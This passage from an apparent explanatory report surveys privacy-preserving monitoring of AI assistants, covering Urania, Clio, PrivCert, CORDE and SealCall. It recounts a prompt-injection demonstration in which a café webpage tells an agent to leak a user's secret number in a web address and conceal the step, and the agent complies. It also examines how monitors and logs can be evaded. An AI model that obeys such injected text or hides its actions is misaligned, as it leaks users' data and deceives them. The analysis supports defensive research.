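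One of Urania's methods for building its keyword list counts how many conversations produced each word, adds noise and keeps the word only if the result is above a threshold. If each conversation can supply up to five words, the threshold is

(1/ε′) × ln[(exp(ε′) + 2δ′ − 1) / ((exp(ε′) + 1) × δ′)], rounded up,

where ε′ is ε divided by five, δ′ is δ divided by five, and ln is the natural logarithm. With an ε of 1 and a δ of one in a million, the threshold is 66. The noise is a random whole number between −66 and 66, and numbers near zero are the most likely.

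| Conversations with the keyword | Chance that the keyword survives |
|---|---|
| 1 | About 1 in 5 million |
| 50 | About 2% |
| 67 | About 55% |
| 100 | 99.9% |
| 133 or more | 100% |

"Investment" is certain to pass this step because the noise can't lower its count below 4,934. "Elmwood" passes only if the noise is exactly 66. A more general word from the man's chat, such as "attack", would probably pass because novelists and gamers use it too, but it would reveal nothing about his plan.

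The software cannot determine whether a rare word comes from a planned attack or from a woman describing her escape from a violent husband, so the guarantee requires it to hide both.

However, the guarantee protects single conversations, and a person may have many. If the man mentioned Elmwood in 200 separate chats, the word would certainly pass this step. Liu and colleagues leave protecting a user's whole history as an open problem. Solving it would give users more privacy but also hide this man again. Even if "Elmwood" appeared on the list, it would have no account name attached, so the provider would have to search its stored chats to find him.

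### Checking whether a private summary is true

Noise and vague keywords can also make a summary wrong. If a private report lists the side effects of medicines as a common topic, a reader cannot tell whether thousands of users discussed them or the model generated a plausible but unsupported claim.

*PrivCert* (Takahashi and Hiraoka, 2026) proposes a way to check such claims. The software first writes a list of possible statements without looking at the private conversations. It then measures the share of conversations that support each statement, adds noise to that share, subtracts a safety margin, and publishes the statement only if the result is above a chosen threshold.

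They tested this on WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, with a threshold of 5% and an ε of 10. Only 1.4% of the statements PrivCert published fell short of the threshold, compared with 62 to 73% for three other methods of writing differentially private text. PrivCert achieved this partly by publishing only 22% of the statements it considered.

Takahashi and Hiraoka also proved how much support a statement needs to have an even chance of being published. If the software may publish a statement with too little support at most 5% of the time, the number of supporting conversations must exceed the highest insufficient count by at least ln(10)/ε. In the WildChat test, 200 statements shared an ε of 10, so each had an ε of 0.05 and needed a margin of at least 47 conversations.

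The same theorem limits what the software can publish when the threshold is a single conversation. If ε is 1 for the statement "someone is planning to attack Elmwood", and the software publishes it at most 5% of the time when no conversation supports it, then it can publish it at most 13.6% of the time when one conversation does. This is another case of the limit on detection under differential privacy derived earlier.

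PrivCert is less suited to finding new kinds of abuse, because it can only confirm statements that someone has already proposed. Clio could find the spam network without anyone knowing to look for it. A provider could use a tool like Clio or Urania to generate statements and PrivCert to check them, as long as the provider counted the privacy loss from both steps.

Other researchers are trying to make private summaries more useful. *SHIP* (2026) compares five differentially private methods, including a version of Urania that takes the analyst's questions into account and arranges its groups in a hierarchy.

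### What this means for safety

Aggregate analysis works best for harms that involve many conversations. It can reveal a spam campaign, a new scam or a sudden rise in questions about a drug. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding "a single example of extreme misuse". A provider can remove Clio's minimum group sizes, as Anthropic does for safety work, but then it is monitoring individuals again. If the system used differential privacy, the provider would have to weaken or abandon the privacy guarantee.

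A gang with 50 accounts might also escape detection. If each account had one conversation about the scam, a keyword unique to the gang would have only about a 2% chance of surviving in the example above. Examining accounts over time, as Anthropic does under its 30-day rule, is a better way to find such a gang.

Aggregate results can still help stop a lone offender indirectly. Suppose thousands of people start using the same trick to get past Claude's refusals. If a summary reveals the trick, Anthropic can train its classifiers to block it, including when one person uses it to plan a poisoning. Anthropic would not need to know who that person is. Clio's fuller descriptions would be more useful here than Urania's keywords, which may be too vague to explain how a trick works, but Clio offers no formal privacy guarantee.

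With this approach, the provider also can't notice a trick until it becomes common. That delay may be acceptable for spam, where the first hundred messages do limited damage, but it is a poor defense against biological weapons, where even one successful user could do unacceptable harm.

### Who can still read the conversations

Clio and Urania limit what analysts and the public learn, but the provider's software still needs readable chats as input. Liu and colleagues note that Urania's guarantee does not address the risks of collecting the data in one place, so courts and hackers could still obtain the stored chats.

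A provider could avoid this by running the analysis inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). Takahashi and Hiraoka mention that some systems for analyzing private data already work this way. In a sealed assistant like Confer, the software would read the chats inside the TEE and release only noisy summaries. Users could check its noise and thresholds through remote attestation.

The operator of a sealed assistant could then learn about widespread new abuse. But the TEE would have to keep some information from each chat until it had enough to combine. Meta, for example, would have to extract the keywords before Incognito Chat erased a session. Outsiders would also find it harder to spot mistakes in the analysis, because the TEE would hide the intermediate steps from them as well as from the operator.

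## CORDE and SealCall: research systems that record or encrypt what a monitor sees

Clio and Urania describe the behavior of large groups, but some checks require examining one person's conversation or one action by an agent. Two research prototypes from late 2026 are designed to make such checks less intrusive. CORDE records everything that leaves a sealed assistant and lets the user read the record. SealCall lets an outside company score an agent's proposed actions while they remain encrypted.

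### Confine or declare

An assistant in a trusted execution environment (TEE) cannot stay completely sealed if it works as an agent. To look up a train, it has to send a website a query that may reveal where the user is going. The provider may also want safety signals or error reports.

Shiina and colleagues built CORDE around a rule they call "confine or declare". Anything derived from a user's data stays inside the TEE by default. It may leave only after the software has recorded, in a log the user can inspect, its exact contents, its recipient and the reason for sending it. Chat summaries and one-word safety verdicts both count as derived data. The rule does not treat encrypted replies to the user, or stored copies that only the TEE can decrypt, as disclosures.

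To apply the rule, the software has to track whose data it is handling. CORDE labels each incoming message with the user's identity and attaches the same label to everything computed from it. Suppose a program searches for "oncologist" if a message mentions a tumor and "dentist" if it mentions a tooth. The programmer wrote both words in advance, but the choice between them reveals something about the user, so the chosen word gets the label too.

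Labeled data cannot go to an outside recipient until the log entry is confirmed. Each entry permits one transmission, only to the recipient it names. A separate tool checks the agent's code for ways around the rule, such as saving private text to an ordinary file. The check took less than eight minutes for the test agent, but the tool assumes that some components, including the software that runs the model, can be trusted.

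### Making sure the user sees the right log

The log runs in its own TEE, separate from the model, and numbers each user's entries. When a user asks for their records, the log's software signs the latest number, say 57, together with a random value that the user's device has just sent, which shows that the answer is fresh. If the device receives entries 1 to 57 with valid signatures, none are missing.

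A dishonest provider could try to get around this by running two logs. The assistant would record its disclosures in one log, and the provider would show the user another that was correctly signed but nearly empty. This is called a split view. Remote attestation alone would not reveal it, because both logs could be running the approved software.

CORDE gives each log its own identity to prevent this. When a log starts, its TEE generates a secret signing key and a matching public key. The assistant can write only to the log with a particular public key. Before the user types anything, their device checks the assistant's software and the public key of the log it uses. Later, the device checks that the records it receives come from the log with that key, so the empty log would fail.

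Saved chats need similar protection, because another copy of the assistant might open them while the user is offline. The log therefore holds the key to the saved chats and releases it only to approved software that writes to the same log.

### A secret lost to a café's website

Shiina and colleagues demonstrated CORDE with an invented example of prompt injection, an attack in which text from a website or document tricks an agent into following an attacker's instructions. A user gives the agent a confidential reference number and tells it not to send the number to any outside service. Later, the user asks when a café opens. The café's page contains instructions for the agent to "verify" itself by opening a web address that includes the number, and not to mention this step. The agent obeys, then replies that the café is open daily from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m.

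CORDE did not prevent the leak, but it logged the full web address, including the secret number, before the agent sent the request. The user could therefore discover the leak, but had to notice the number in the address, because the stated reason in the log was only "execute the model-selected external tool".

The user then asks the provider to investigate, without revealing the number. A second agent inside the TEE reads the saved chat and reports that the instruction came from the café's page. CORDE logs this report before the provider receives it, so the user can confirm that the provider got an explanation but not the number.

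An investigator like this could help the operator of a sealed assistant such as Confer, who otherwise cannot look into a complaint. But the provider's access then depends on the questions it asks and on how well the investigating agent follows instructions. The report left out the secret number because the model obeyed a request to omit it, and no separate filter removed it. If the provider asked whether a user had ever described violent thoughts, CORDE would record the answer without checking whether the question was fair.

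### The cost of logging and the need for readers

The researchers measured how much CORDE slows an agent on AppWorld, a set of tasks that use simulated versions of services such as Amazon and Spotify. They ran 723 tasks with and without CORDE. The agent averaged 18.5 outside requests per task, and CORDE logged each one. The average task took 154.34 seconds with CORDE and 153.66 without it, an increase of 0.44%. When they timed the log entries directly, logging took 0.8 seconds per task, or about 0.52% of the average task time.

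The agent completed only 13% of the tasks in either case, so this tested speed and record-keeping more than it tested a useful assistant. The added 0.8 seconds was a small percentage of the running time partly because the model was slow. If the agent worked ten times as fast, the delay would add about 5%. All 13,402 requests that reached the simulated services matched an entry in the log.

Reading the log takes much more effort than writing it. Ten such tasks a day would produce about 185 entries, and few people would check them all. Software on the user's device could search the entries for passwords or medical terms, but it might miss a secret the agent had reworded.

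The design also assumes that the provider will avoid any cheating that users could detect. A provider could log a message in a code that only it understands and hope that nobody asks about the meaningless text. Shiina and colleagues expect the risk to its reputation to deter the provider. This assumption is reasonable for a large company whose users include security researchers, but weaker for a small company that nobody is watching.

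CORDE's users must also trust the TEE hardware, whose weaknesses were discussed under Confer, and either review the code or rely on someone who has. If too many of the log's machines fail at once, users may lose access to their records. They would see an error but could not tell whether an accident or a cover-up caused it.

### When the user is the suspect

A log that the user can read is a problem when the disclosure is a safety report about that user. Suppose software in the TEE flags a man as planning to kill his landlord and sends a warning to the provider. The warning also appears in his log, with its exact wording and recipient. He could then hide his weapon, act sooner or switch to a model on his own laptop.

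A novelist whom the software had flagged by mistake could use the same entry to see what the provider had learned and object before anyone called the police. Most flagged users are probably harmless, so far more people might benefit from the notice than misuse it, though the few who misused it could do serious harm.

In a similar situation, US federal law forbids a bank that reports a suspicious transaction to the government from telling the people involved, even if it made the report voluntarily. According to *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018), US judges also frequently seal surveillance orders and forbid technology companies to tell the target, who might otherwise sabotage the investigation.

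Secrecy can also hide abuse. Frankle and colleagues mention a Brooklyn prosecutor arrested in 2016 for spying on a love interest and forging judges' signatures to keep the surveillance going for about a year. They also cite Judge Stephen Smith's complaint that courts forget many sealed orders, so secrecy meant to be temporary becomes permanent.

Under the proposal, judges would post a cryptographic commitment to each order on a public ledger. The commitment hides the order's contents but prevents the judge from secretly changing the order later. Other cryptographic methods would let the public check that a company's disclosure matched a judge's order, and count orders across many courts, without reading any of the orders.

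An assistant could use the same idea to delay notice to a suspect. The log would contain a sealed entry that the user could open after, say, 90 days, unless a judge extended the period. But seeing the sealed entry could be enough to warn the user. To avoid this, the software could add empty sealed entries to everyone's log at random, much as Apple planned to mix fake vouchers with real ones. Neither a suspect nor the novelist could then tell whether a sealed entry contained a report until they could open it.

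The delay matters most for long investigations. If someone is about to commit murder, the police may reach that person before they've read the log. In a case like Tumbler Ridge, where eight months passed between the flag and the attack, a suspect would have plenty of time to read it.

### How SealCall checks an action it cannot read

CORDE records what a monitor receives, while SealCall tries to prevent the monitor from receiving anything readable. Suppose an office agent can see a company's internal prices, and an employee tells it to send a customer only the public quotation. An outside security firm could check the agent's email for confidential prices before it is sent. To do so, the firm would ordinarily need to see the employee's instruction, the email, the recipient and the source of the figures, so it would learn the confidential prices even if it blocked the email.

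Luo, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks*, describe how SealCall avoids this by dividing the check into three layers:

1. **The user's side prepares the evidence.** A program called the controller, which the user or their company trusts, selects the relevant text and converts it into a list of 128 or 256 numbers. It encrypts the list and keeps the only key that can decrypt it.
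2. **The outside auditor calculates the scores.** It holds keys that allow it to compute on the encrypted numbers but not to read them. It compares the list with encrypted examples of unsafe actions and returns an encrypted similarity score for each example.
3. **The user's side decides.** The controller decrypts the scores and blocks the action if the highest one reaches a set threshold. Otherwise it releases exactly the action that the auditor scored. If the agent has since changed the recipient, the controller requests a new check.

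SealCall uses homomorphic encryption, but it is reasonably fast because the auditor only multiplies pairs of numbers and adds the results. With 256 numbers and 16 unsafe examples, each scoring operation took an average of 0.176 seconds on a single thread of a laptop processor, excluding network delays and the preparation of the text. With preparation, the average was 0.66 seconds.

The encrypted arithmetic is slightly inexact, so an error could change a decision when the score is very close to the threshold. The largest error in the tests was about 0.00001. Luo and colleagues compared encrypted and unencrypted decisions in 760 test records, covering SealCall's scoring method and three alternatives, and the decisions matched every time.

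### What an F1 of 0.840 means

Matching the unencrypted decisions does not make the decisions correct. To measure accuracy, Luo and colleagues used 1,252 recorded agent actions, of which 717 were safe and 535 unsafe. SealCall achieved a mean F1 score of 0.840 over five runs. F1 combines missed unsafe actions and false positives in one number, where 1 is perfect:

F1 = 2 × unsafe actions blocked / (2 × unsafe actions blocked + safe actions blocked + unsafe actions allowed)

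At the threshold that produced this score, SealCall wrongly blocked 11.2% of the safe actions. We can estimate the number of each kind of decision from these figures.

| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 535 unsafe actions | 446 | 89 |
| 717 safe actions | 80 | 637 |

SealCall therefore missed about one unsafe action in six and blocked about one safe action in nine. If these errors were independent, an agent making 18.5 requests per task, as in AppWorld, would have at least one action wrongly blocked in about 89% of harmless tasks.

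Unsafe actions made up 43% of the test set but would probably be much rarer in an ordinary office. If one action in 1,000 were unsafe and SealCall's error rates for safe and unsafe actions stayed the same, only about one block in 135 would be correct, and the F1 score would fall to about 0.015.

Most of the error comes from the scoring method rather than the encryption. Logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier, achieved an F1 of 0.913 on the same data and was about four times as fast in the encrypted timing test. But SealCall's method shows the controller which unsafe example an action most resembles, so a person can inspect the comparison.

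A classifier that used only the tool's name also had a higher F1 score (0.846) than SealCall (0.812) when both used thresholds meant to limit false positives to 10%. Some tools may have appeared more often in the unsafe examples, so a good score on this test does not necessarily show that a system bases its decisions on what the user allowed.

Luo and colleagues tested that understanding with 80 invented situations. They kept the agent's action the same and changed only the permission, for instance by naming a different approved recipient. Each situation had a safe and an unsafe version, each worded two ways, which made four cases. Neither SealCall nor any alternative they tested got all four cases right in any situation. SealCall is therefore not yet reliable enough for the office email, where the safety of an action depends on what the employee permitted.

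### Who can act on the result

SealCall protects users from mistakes by their own agents, but it does not protect other people from a malicious user. The user's side holds the decryption key and makes the final decision. A user who wants an agent to break into a hospital's network can ignore the score, and the auditor will never know what the score was.

The user's side also has to trust the auditor to calculate the score correctly, because SealCall cannot detect a false score. SealCall does not keep the auditor's unsafe examples secret from the controller, which could work them out by submitting specially chosen lists of numbers.

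This weakens the case for sending the calculation to the auditor. If the auditor is willing to let its customer learn the examples, it could send them directly. The customer could score each action on its own machine in about 19 millionths of a second, roughly 9,000 times as fast as with encryption, without sending the auditor any private data. The auditor would still need to send updates as it learned about new attacks.

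Encrypted checks can also restrict the user. *HE-Guardrail* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the provider runs both the language model and a safety check on encrypted text. The check's result stays encrypted, but the provider's server can use it to return either the model's answer or a refusal. The user can decrypt only what the server returns. The encrypted checks reached the same decision as ordinary ones in 99.7% of cases.

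As with the sealed classifier discussed earlier, the provider never learns that the system refused a request. Min and colleagues also say that detecting misuse spread over several messages is still an open problem.

CORDE gives a provider more power to act, because the provider can receive a readable report and respond to it. But CORDE doesn't limit how much the report contains, so a provider could declare a whole conversation and still follow the rule. OpenAI's narrow safety signals do limit the size of each disclosure, so Shiina and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. Users could then see every signal about them.

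### How far the designs are from a public assistant

Tetali of OpenAI calls this kind of work "an open area of exploration". Neither CORDE nor SealCall has run at the scale of a public assistant, but their published speeds allow rough estimates.

CORDE's log handled 877 entries per second on three small server nodes, or about 76 million a day. If a billion users each caused one disclosure a day, spread evenly over time, the provider would need about 13 such logs. A provider can divide users among separate logs, so speed is unlikely to be the main obstacle. It would probably be harder to keep the records available for years and to get independent experts to review each version of the software.

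CORDE also rejects attempts to combine data from different users. It could record a report about one scammer, but it could not compare 50 accounts to discover that they belong to the same gang. Allowing such comparisons would raise the question of who may read the resulting report, since it might include private information from an innocent person's chat.

SealCall's calculations also need little enough computing power for wide use. A billion a day would keep about 2,000 processor threads busy, not counting preparation and communication. But such simple calculations make many mistakes. A language model can judge context better, though running one on encrypted text takes an enormous amount of computing power.

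*TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the faster results. A model with eight billion parameters took 94.5 seconds to process 128 encrypted tokens, roughly 100 words, on one Nvidia H100 graphics processor, and 25.3 seconds on eight. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation...* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 366.4 seconds for an input of the same length on one H100.

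At the speed You and colleagues achieved on a single processor, reading one such message a day from each of a billion users would keep about 1.1 million H100s running around the clock. That figure covers only the safety check's reading of the message, not the assistant's answer, and many conversations are much longer than 100 words. A classifier in a TEE avoids most of this computation, but users then have to trust the hardware.
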